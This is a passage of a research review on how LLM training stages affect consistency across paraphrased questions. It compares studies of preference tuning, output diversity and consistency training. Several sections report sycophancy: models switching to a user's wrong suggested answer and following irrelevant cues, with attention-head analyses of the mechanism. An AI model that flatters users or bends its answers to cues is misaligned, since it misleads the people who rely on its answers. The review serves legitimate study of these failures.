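If tuning raised the model's confidence and the distance between its answers to different wordings, but the same questions as before had answers that changed with the wording, greater confidence would be the simplest explanation for the increased distance. Greater confidence couldn't by itself explain inconsistent answers to questions that the base model had answered the same way under every wording.

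## Which stage of training changes consistency

Prediction 2 is that models lose consistency during preference tuning, not instruction tuning. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't test this, even with fair scoring, because the chat model has gone through both stages. Suppose a base model flips its answer on 20% of questions and its chat version on 30%. Instruction tuning may have changed nothing and preference tuning may have added all ten points, as predicted. But instruction tuning may also have raised the share to 40% before preference tuning lowered it to 30%, which would mean preference tuning made the model more consistent.

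Telling these cases apart requires checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage. Most companies keep theirs private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models and for Tülu 3, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. RLVR is not preference tuning, so a finished model from these families has also been through a stage that the hypothesis doesn't mention. The preference data are also largely synthetic, so the checkpoints can show how DPO affects a model but not how human judges' preferences affect it.

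No study appears to have measured paraphrase consistency at each of these checkpoints, so the only evidence on Prediction 2 comes from related measures.

### Reworded instructions before and after fine-tuning

The closest experiment used paraphrases but covered only supervised fine-tuning. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* further trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per training run. It then scored how well each model ranked passages, from 0 to 1, under each of ten paraphrased instructions that did not appear in training. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores.

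| Model | Before training | After training with instruction A | After training with instruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training on a single wording made the two smaller models much more consistent on wordings they had never seen. Overfitting to the training wording would have had the opposite effect. The models' rankings also improved, so part of the gain in consistency may come from getting better at the task.

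For the 8B model, neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions is. Both runs used the same queries, passages, labels and objective. Instruction B was longer and defined relevance more strictly, which was enough to change the result. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, but Mistral-7B did not.

On a second task, judging whether products match a search, the effect of training depended on how the researchers scored the answers. When the 8B model wrote its answer, its sensitivity rose after training from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171. When they instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity either fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or rose slightly to 0.0138.

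These models were already instruction-tuned when the experiment began, so it can't show how instruction tuning affects a base model. The best evidence on that is still the comparison by Fierro and colleagues, in which instruction tuning made LLaMA-7b more consistent on factual paraphrases or left it about the same. Both studies fit the part of Prediction 2 that instruction tuning doesn't cause inconsistency, but neither tested preference tuning.

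### Sensitivity to superficial features of a text

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tracked a related kind of sensitivity through all three training stages. They gave models a question and a passage, and checked whether the answer followed the passage. In two of their three data sets, the passages contradict well-known facts, so a model that gives the passage's answer must have used the passage. The researchers then measured how well superficial features of the passage, such as length and fluency, predicted whether the model would follow it.

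Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher value of the feature than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 means the feature predicts success no better than chance.

SFT made all four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, and OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B) more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. It did not make them more accurate.

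The effect of DPO varied. It returned the sensitivities of Llama 3.2 1B to roughly their level before SFT, but strengthened Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity to wording shared with the question. RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effect.

Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the contrast to the preference data. In the 8B model's data, the preferred answers scored 0.031 higher than the rejected ones on word overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. In the 1B model's data, the gap was only 0.008. The gap in reading ease was 211 points for the 8B model and 6 for the 1B model. Some very unusual texts probably account for much of the 211-point gap, because the rejected answers averaged −166 on a scale where ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100.

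Two models and two data sets are too few to establish this explanation, especially since the models also differ in size. The pattern was less regular on the third data set, where models verify claims. But if the explanation is right, the same DPO objective can remove or strengthen a sensitivity, depending on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

Paraphrasing a text can change its length, fluency and overlap with other text, so a model sensitive to these features might answer two wordings differently. In the study, the unwanted sensitivity appeared at SFT, and DPO sometimes reversed it. This conflicts with Prediction 2 only by analogy, because the study compared different questions and passages and did not reword any of them.

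### Stances on contested questions

The losses Moore and colleagues found were on contested questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how training shapes a model's stances on such questions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models themselves so they could change the data while keeping the method fixed. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

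SFT changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

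Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-tuning methods to one standard data set, UltraFeedback. PPO is the usual form of RLHF, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. The table shows how the probability of each stance changed.

| Method | Immigration: support | Neutral | Oppose | Climate change: support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
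| PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, although a shift of 0.27 is not negligible. They attribute the weak effect to standard preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stances. When they built a synthetic dataset whose preferred and rejected answers differed in stance, preference tuning could change the model's stances.

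The training objective also mattered. With the same preference data, PPO and SimPO mostly turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO turned them into opposed ones.

A model's average stance is weak evidence of its consistency. If half its answers support immigration, it might answer each question the same way however it is worded, or reverse itself whenever the wording changes. The study shows which training stage shifts a model's opinions, but the effect on consistency across paraphrases could be different.

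Two smaller results also suggest that preference tuning plays a modest role. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice to the checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found no systematic variation due to DPO or the final stage. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), models' political stances at the base, SFT and DPO stages correlated at .91 to .96 with the stances in the training documents. But the data sets for all the stages lean the same way, so we can't tell from these correlations which stage produced the stances.

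### Cues in the prompt

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when a multiple-choice question included a cue for the wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B."

Their work shows that comparing base and chat models in chat format can be misleading. When both were prompted that way, tuning seemed to increase cue-following in four of six model families. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, which both kinds of model can process, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four families that had shown it, and tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six families.

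Instruction tuning alone can make a model follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, and did not reward it for agreeing with anyone. It then followed cues at least as often as Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples.

The researchers also compared DPO checkpoints with the final models trained from them, for Tülu 3 at two sizes and OLMo 2 at three. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 tests. An automatic check supplies the reward in this final stage, so the increase can't come directly from judges who like agreement. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which starts from the same base as Tülu 3, was less susceptible to the cue than the final Tülu model by 0.15 to 0.16. A neutral paraphrase contains no such cue, but these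 results show that responsiveness can change both before and after preference tuning.

### Where answers become less varied

Researchers have studied how each training stage changes the variety of a model's answers more thoroughly than how it changes their consistency. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

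Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Think's SFT data came from two other models, and Instruct's came from more sources. Olmo 3 RL-Zero is the base model trained with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
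|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods and ended with similar diversity, but they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the data, saying that Think's narrow SFT data left little diversity for DPO to remove. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Instruct's figure of −38 therefore combines Think's earlier loss with a partial recovery.

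Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reports a similar loss of diversity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question, grouped similar ones, and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, the share of such questions rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the instruct version, and diversity fell by a factor of 2.6.

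Liu blames DPO because the share in another model, Zephyr, rose from 0.0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But that increase is far smaller than Qwen's, and Tülu 3 reached only 0.5% after both DPO and RLVR. These differences suggest that the training recipe matters more than whether it includes DPO.

A model can give less varied answers to each prompt and still answer two wordings of a question differently. Suppose a tuned model always gives answer X under one wording and answer Y under another. Its answers have no diversity under either wording, but they depend entirely on which wording is used. A base model might spread its answers over nine possibilities in the same proportions under both wordings, so its answers would be very diverse but unaffected by the wording. In the variance formula from the first section, these studies measure only the variation within a wording.

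Even answers to a single prompt can look alike and still conflict. On a set of value-laden prompts, Think's answers were 78% less diverse than the base model's, yet they still tended to contradict one another, according to an automatic classifier. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching training stages. The distance in meaning between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Preference tuning seems to make different models' answers more similar in content. If it also makes a single model's answers more similar across rewordings of a question, it should make that model more consistent, but the paper did not test rewordings.

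### Objective, data or earlier stage

Comparing public checkpoints can't establish what caused a change between stages, because each stage changes the data and the objective together and starts from the previous stage's model. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call such comparisons observational for this reason. They tested whether OLMo-2-7B could recall which of several listed items belonged together. It failed in 194 of 400 trials as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Nearly all of the improvement came at the SFT stage, but the counts don't separate the effect of imitation as a method from the effect of the particular examples imitated.

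Experiments that change only the training objective or only the data show that both matter. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO data lowered scores on every benchmark, while DPO on the same data raised performance. The objective made the difference there, although DPO also had the rejected answers to learn from. Bhatia and colleagues' three methods also gave different results with identical data. As for the effect of data, Bhatia and colleagues changed a model's stances by changing its SFT data, and a longer training instruction alone changed the sensitivity of Qwen3 8B.

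The evidence suggests that changes in consistency come more from the data and the earlier SFT stage than from preference tuning itself. An objective like DPO's amplifies whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and the result also depends on how SFT has already changed the model. Preference tuning could still lower paraphrase consistency when the preferred answers vary with wording, as the formulas predict. Researchers could test this by running DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint on paraphrased questions, once with preferred answers that agree across wordings and once with preferred answers that don't. Counting answer flips before and after each run would separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

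## Whether sensitivity to wording is the same as eagerness to please

Prediction 3 is that models that lose consistency also become more likely to follow users' cues. Testing this requires separating three ways of changing a question, because only some of them indicate what answer the user wants.

| Change | Example | Hint at a wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" | none |
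| Leading question | "Surely euthanasia is morally acceptable?" | in the phrasing |
| Stated opinion | "I think euthanasia is morally acceptable. Do you?" | explicit |

Studies of sycophancy mostly use prompts in which the user states an opinion. Neutral paraphrases contain no such opinion, so eagerness to please could explain inconsistent answers to them only if the model treats harmless differences in phrasing as faint hints about what the user wants to hear.

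A simple formula shows what this would involve:

log-odds of yes = the model's own leaning + *b* × strength of the hint

If a user's stated opinion shifts the log-odds of a yes by 4, a neutral rewording that hints at an answer one-twentieth as strongly would shift them by 0.2. That can flip the answer only if the model already gave yes a probability between 45% and 55%. Eagerness to please could therefore explain flips on questions where a model is almost undecided, but not confident reversals, unless neutral wordings hint at an answer far more strongly to models than to people.

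Training that raises or lowers *b* would test whether it causes both sycophancy and neutral flips. If it does, both should change. If neutral flips have another cause, such as answers tied to particular strings of words, sycophancy could change a lot while answers to paraphrases varied as much as before.

A stated opinion also adds a sentence to the prompt, and any added sentence might change the answer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) separates the two effects by measuring a model's bias with no added user turn, with a neutral one and with a biased one. Suppose the measured bias is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.20 in these conditions. The extra text accounts for 0.06 of the increase and its biased content for 0.04. A study without the neutral condition would attribute the whole 0.10 increase to the content.

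### Tracing a stated opinion through a model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry a user's opinion to the answer. They studied attention heads, small components that move information from one position in the text to another. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure was as follows:

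1. Give the model a multiple-choice science question that it answers correctly.
2. Add a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and keep the question only if the model switches to that answer.
3. Run the prompt with the opinion again, but replace one head's output at the last token with its output from the prompt without the opinion.
4. Measure how far this replacement, called patching, moves the model back towards its original answer.

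The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer the user suggested. The head's effect is

(Δ after patching − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ without the opinion − Δ with the opinion)

An effect of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and −1.3 after patching one head, the effect is 0.7/6, or about 0.12.

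An attention head could have a large effect just because it helps select whichever answer the model gives. To identify such heads, Chen and colleagues swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one without stating any opinion, so the correct letter changed for a legitimate reason. Heads that matter in both tests retrieve answers, while heads that matter only in the test with an opinion carry that opinion. The opinion begins to take effect around layer 12, and answer retrieval starts at layer 17. Patching four opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

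The researchers repeated the analysis on the base model:

| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, base model | .051 | about .12 |
| Average effect of the same heads, tuned model | .116 | about .12 |
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects (1 = no change) | 1.33 | 1.01 |

Both mechanisms already exist in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the attention heads that carry an opinion and barely changes answer retrieval.

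The figures of .051 and .116 are shares of the total shift that the opinion causes in each model. The increase means that these heads carry a larger share of the opinion's influence in the tuned model, but not necessarily that the opinion has twice as much influence. Choosing the ten opinion heads that were strongest in the tuned model also favours that model, and the slope of 1.33 across all the early heads suggests a smaller increase. Only the tuned model received its prompts in chat format, which may also contribute to the increase. Because the comparison covers only the base and finished models, it can't show whether preference tuning caused the change.

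The opinion heads respond more to the user's meaning than to the wording. Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Only four did when the user only expressed doubt, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The correlation between the early heads' effects in the new and original settings was 0.86 for the descriptions and 0.27 for the doubt.

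Two forms of sycophancy thus rely on largely different heads in this model, depending on whether the user names an answer. A neutral paraphrase neither names an answer nor expresses doubt. If the opinion heads carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, as Chen and colleagues argue, a neutral paraphrase contains no preferred answer for them to refer to. However, the researchers didn't test paraphrases of the question, so it is unknown whether these heads play any part when a neutral paraphrase changes the model's answer.

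### Where two studies of cues agree

Two other papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, seem to disagree about where cue-following comes from. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, described in the previous section, finds that the attention heads responsible for it already exist in base models. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning largely shapes how susceptible a model is to these cues. They tested seven kinds of cue on five pairs of base and tuned models. In four pairs, the base model switched to the cued answer 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned one.

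Much of this conflict probably comes from the prompts. In the second paper, each base model received the same chat-format prompts as its tuned version, and chat format hides cue-following in most base models, as the previous section explained.

Across the papers, post-training changes how a model uses cues in a conversation, and much of this change comes before preference tuning. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Because these are percentages of each model's correct answers, they account for differences in how many questions each model got right, but the base model's correct answers in this format may still be unusual.

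Cue-following can appear even without fine-tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before a question to a Llama 3.1 base model. The model then followed the cue on 46% of the questions it had answered correctly without the cue. When the same texts had no speaker labels, the figure was zero.

The papers also differ on whether cues share a mechanism. In three of the five models tested in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, patching the same eight heads undid 69% to 92% of the switches from four kinds of cue, while patching random sets of heads undid at most 8%. The other paper looked for the direction in a model's internal state that best separates following a cue from resisting it. Each kind of cue had its own direction, and in Llama the directions for a user's suggestion and for a fake earlier answer by the model pointed slightly opposite ways.

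These results are compatible if the same heads pass on different signals for different cues. In Llama, subtracting the direction for one kind of cue corrected 29.2% of the errors that kind caused and 21.9% of the errors other kinds caused, while subtracting a random direction corrected 0.8%. So the mechanisms overlap but are not identical.

Some of the cues that act through the shared heads have nothing to do with pleasing a user. One is an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, such as its first letter. In another test, Gemma 2 2B received a hint that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. It chose that option on 71% of the questions, compared with 14% without the hint. This is hard to explain as an attempt to give the user the answer they want. The model seems more likely to choose any option that the prompt singles out, so "eagerness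 to please" is a doubtful description even of cue-following.

The timing also counts against Prediction 3. Instruction tuning greatly increased cue-following in OLMo 2, and training on about 200 ordinary examples did so in Llama 3.1. Yet the ten instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7b that Fierro and colleagues tested were about as consistent across factual paraphrases as their base model, or more so. Because these are different models, instruction tuning might still increase cue-following and reduce consistency within the same model. But so far, the stage that most increases cue-following hasn't been shown to reduce paraphrase consistency.

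### Training against cues left sensitivity to wording unchanged

The strongest evidence for two separate tendencies comes from an experiment that reduced one and then measured the other. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to resist suggestions from users. Their method needs no correct answers:

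1. Ask the model a question without a cue and save its answer, including any reasoning.
2. Add a suggestion for a randomly chosen option, such as "I think the answer is (B)". The suggestion is sometimes right, so the model can't succeed by always rejecting it.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the prompt with the suggestion.

The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varied where it appeared in the prompt. They mixed 10,000 of these examples with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They further trained a control model on its own answers to questions without suggestions.

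They measured the effect of most cues as the share of answers that matched the cued wrong option, minus the share that matched it without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and for the order of the options, they counted how often the answer changed.

To test whether the training also improved consistency across paraphrases, Chua and colleagues took 600 questions and had GPT-4 write ten versions of each. They checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. The model answered each version once, after reasoning step by step and without random sampling. The researchers then calculated the entropy of its ten answers:

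entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the ten versions that received a given answer. It is 0 bits if all ten answers agree. If the model answers A seven times, B twice and C once, it is 1.16 bits. With eight As, one B and one C, it is 0.92.

| | Original GPT-3.5 | Control | Trained against suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a user's suggestion | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Answers changed after "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
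| Average effect of eight cue types not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |
| Answers changed by the order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Entropy across paraphrases, in bits | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The training nearly eliminated the effect of suggestions and weakened most other cues, yet answers varied across paraphrases exactly as much as in the control. Lower entropy was possible, since GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits on the same test. If responding to hints had caused much of the variation, the training should have lowered the entropy.

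The order of the options also continued to affect the model's answers. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. A neutral paraphrase has no such text either, since it changes the question itself.

However, some of the paraphrases weren't neutral. GPT-4's instructions allowed slang, typing errors and irrelevant context, and some of these changes could make a question harder to understand. Mixing these with neutral paraphrases could have hidden a small improvement on the neutral ones. All the questions also had correct answers, whereas the losses that Moore and colleagues found were on contested questions, where a model might rely more on hints.

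### Whether the training missed a shared cause

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the training taught GPT-3.5 to ignore certain kinds of added text but did not remove a deeper responsiveness to users, which could still make the model change its answers when a question is reworded neutrally.

Later work makes the first part of this reply plausible. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied Chua and colleagues' method and three newer ones to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four methods reduced the influence of the cue they trained against, but the effect depended heavily on where the cue appeared. In training, the cue always came before the question. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its influence, and Chua and colleagues' method made Llama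 slightly more susceptible to it than before.

The heads also stayed in use. After training, the researchers patched the heads identified in *Many Biases, One Circuit* and corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training can therefore suppress a cue's effect without removing the mechanism that produces it.

But the reply fits GPT-3.5 less well, because that model learned something broader than a rule about one kind of sentence. Chua and colleagues trained it on one kind of cue, and the training also weakened very different ones. For example, the effect of a pattern of black squares beside the correct answers in earlier examples fell from 52% to 21%. On Llama, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that the same method barely changed the effect of untrained cue types. One reason may be that their cues always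 appeared in the same place. Chua and colleagues also got weaker transfer with less varied training, when they used only one wording of the suggestion.

The reply also depends on the surviving mechanism affecting neutral paraphrases, and neither the position tests nor the patching results are evidence either way. Two experiments could test this directly.

The first experiment would apply Chen and colleagues' patching to paraphrases. Researchers would collect questions on which a tuned model's answer flips between two neutral wordings, replace each head's output under one wording with its output under the other, and record which heads restore the first answer. They could then compare these heads with those that carry a stated opinion. A correlation near the 0.86 that Chen and colleagues found for reworded opinions would be strong evidence of a shared cause, while one near zero would suggest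 separate causes.

The second experiment would reverse Chua and colleagues' by training a model to give the same answer to neutral paraphrases of a question, with no cues in the data, and then measuring its response to stated opinions. It would need the same kind of control, because further training alone reduced the effect of suggestions from 23% to 16%.

| Intervention | If there is a shared cause | If there are two tendencies |
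|---|---|---|
| Disable the heads that carry opinions | fewer flips on cues and on paraphrases | fewer flips on cues only |
| Train on neutral paraphrases | less cue-following than in the control | cue-following as in the control |
| Train against cues | fewer flips on paraphrases, unless training only hides the cue | no change on paraphrases |

The last row is the experiment that Chua and colleagues ran. It can't settle the question alone, because a result of no change on paraphrases is consistent with both accounts. Disabling the opinion heads avoids this problem because it acts on the mechanism directly.

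Either experiment should also record which way the model's answers flip. People who haven't seen those answers could judge which answer, if any, each wording seems to invite. If most flips were towards the invited answer, that would be evidence of eagerness to please, provided the researchers also account for a general preference for "yes" or "no" like the one in the studies of moral advice.

Prediction 3 is about change during training, so testing it also requires both measurements on the same checkpoints. OLMo 2 is a good candidate because its cue-following rose sharply at SFT. If both problems have the same cause, answer flips on neutral paraphrases should rise at that stage too.

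## What consistency costs in helpfulness

Prediction 4 is that training a model to ignore rewordings will also make it ignore differences that matter. Testing this requires measuring both how often the model changes its answer when it shouldn't and how often it changes its answer when it should. A model that always gives the same reply would get a perfect score on the first measure even though it never changes its answer when it should.

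### When an answer should change

The way people phrase a question reveals things about them. A nurse who asks about "eligibility criteria for assisted dying" probably wants more technical detail than a teenager who asks what euthanasia is. A student preparing for a debate may want a long argument for one side. Someone who writes "I keep thinking about euthanasia since my diagnosis" may be in distress, and a list of legal requirements would be a poor reply.

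In these cases the tone, level of detail and emphasis should change, but the substance should not. The law is the same for the nurse and the teenager. Their difference in expertise doesn't justify a model telling one of them that euthanasia is morally acceptable and the other that it isn't.

The substance of an answer should change when the question's meaning does, even if the two questions look alike. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AmbigQA, a data set of such near-identical questions. *The Simpsons* first aired as a short on another show in April 1987 and as a half-hour programme in December 1989, so a few words in a question about when it first aired determine which date is correct.

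Facts about the user can also call for a different answer. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that answers should vary only with explicit and legitimate information about the user. In their examples, medical guidance should depend on age or pregnancy, and tutoring on what the student already knows, but an answer about warranty cover should stay the same however a customer phrases the question.

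A simple model of detection shows how consistency and responsiveness are related. Suppose a language model estimates, with random error, how much each rewording changes a question's meaning, and changes its answer when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for rewordings that keep the meaning, and a higher mean for rewordings that change it.

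| | Threshold | Mean size of a real difference | Changes its answer when it shouldn't | Changes its answer when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| Less responsive | 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| More discriminating | 2 | 3 | 2% | 84% |

In the second row, the model becomes consistent by responding less to every rewording, which matches Prediction 4. In the third row, it becomes equally consistent by getting better at telling the two kinds of rewording apart, and it loses no helpfulness. A test that uses only paraphrases can't distinguish these two outcomes.

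General benchmarks can also fail to show the difference. If 2 in 100 questions depend on a detail that training has made the model ignore, getting them wrong lowers accuracy by only two points.

### A range of views or a settled answer

It is less clear that the substance of an answer should stay the same when the question is contested. Moore, who argues for variation, worries that a model that always gives the same view on a contested topic spreads that view to all its users. In the Stanford HAI article, he asks who should decide which values a model has, and suggests training models towards pluralism, so that they "represent a distribution of ideas".

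A chat model could do this in at least three ways. Suppose 60% of the public thinks euthanasia is acceptable:

- The model explains the main positions in every conversation.
- It draws its answer at random and says yes 60% of the time, whatever the wording.
- It says yes to every user who phrases the question one way and no to every user who phrases it another way, and 60% of users happen to choose the first phrasing.

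Only the third model is inconsistent across paraphrases. Its answers match public opinion overall, but the view each user gets depends on how they happened to word the question. Pluralism is an argument for the first model and perhaps the second, but not for the third.

The case against contradictory answers is that they mislead the people who rely on them. A user may take a confident yes as a considered judgement, without knowing that slightly different wording would have produced a confident no. In the moral dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues tested, for example, rephrasing the question could change which action a chatbot recommended.

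Prabhune and colleagues compare an inconsistent model to a professional who answers the same question differently on different days. They also point to legal risk, citing a British Columbia tribunal that found liability for a false statement generated by AI. But that case is about accuracy, since a chatbot that gave every customer the same false statement would have been just as wrong. The lawsuits over biased hiring software that they also cite are more relevant, because the complaint is unequal treatment. Neither kind of case shows how contradictory advice affects what users believe or do.

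A model can meet both concerns by setting out the main positions however the question is worded. This won't satisfy a user who wants a one-word verdict or a recommendation, so for those requests the developer has to choose between a model that always gives the same answer and one whose answers vary.

### Training on paraphrases

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to check their answers against a paraphrase. Two commercial models each reworded multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then answered the original and both rewordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the 10,274 questions for which Llama got one or two of the three versions, but not all three, right in every order.

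The training was supervised fine-tuning. Each example includes an instruction to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the model would choose the same option for both. Choi then measured each model's accuracy on the three versions of every test question and took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score is a logarithm of the average standard deviation. The table shows the average itself, calculated from that score.

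| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread across wordings before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 0.220 | 0.162 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 0.264 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 0.151 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 0.139 | 0.132 |
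| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Consistency and accuracy each improved in five of the six comparisons. Accuracy fell only for Llama in mathematics, by 5.3 points, although its answers became more consistent. Choi sees this as a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness in small models.

Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated. Choi selected the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would tend to reduce the number it answers inconsistently. The results for Mistral and Qwen don't have this problem, and their gains are smaller.

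The study measures lost helpfulness only as lost accuracy. Each test question has the same right answer in all three wordings, so a model could stop noticing small differences in meaning without losing accuracy. The accuracy gains are reassuring about the models' general ability, but they don't show whether the models moved to the second or third row of the detection table.

Raj and colleagues used a stronger model to write the training data, in a procedure they call Chain of Guidance:

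1. Paraphrase a question by one of four rules, such as replacing words with synonyms or changing the conjunctions.
2. Have the model answer each paraphrase, then shorten each answer to a word or two.
3. For each paraphrase, have the model pick the most correct answer from a list of these short answers and the known correct one.
4. Fine-tune a smaller chat model on the paraphrases and the chosen answers.

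They applied this to Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and report that fine-tuning made the models more than twice as consistent, including on data sets they hadn't trained on. They measured consistency as the average similarity in meaning between answers to different paraphrases of the same question. To check whether the models had become worse at other tasks, they ran a standard set of general benchmarks, and report that the models still performed well.

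Raj and colleagues could have tested responsiveness with AmbigQA, which was one of their sources. After training, they could have asked the model the two questions about *The Simpsons* and checked that it still gave a different date for each. Their consistency score can't measure this, because it only compares answers to paraphrases of the same question.

Training on these paraphrases may lead a model to overlook real differences between questions. To illustrate changing conjunctions, the instructions turn "Did you want to go to the store, but were you too busy?" into "Although you were busy, did you still want to go to the store?" Only the second question presupposes that the person was busy, so someone who wanted to go and had plenty of time should answer the two differently. A model trained on many pairs like this would learn to treat them as the same question.

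Prabhune and colleagues tried to reward consistency and helpfulness together, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several answers, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The reward for each answer is

α × helpfulness + β × stability, with α + β = 1

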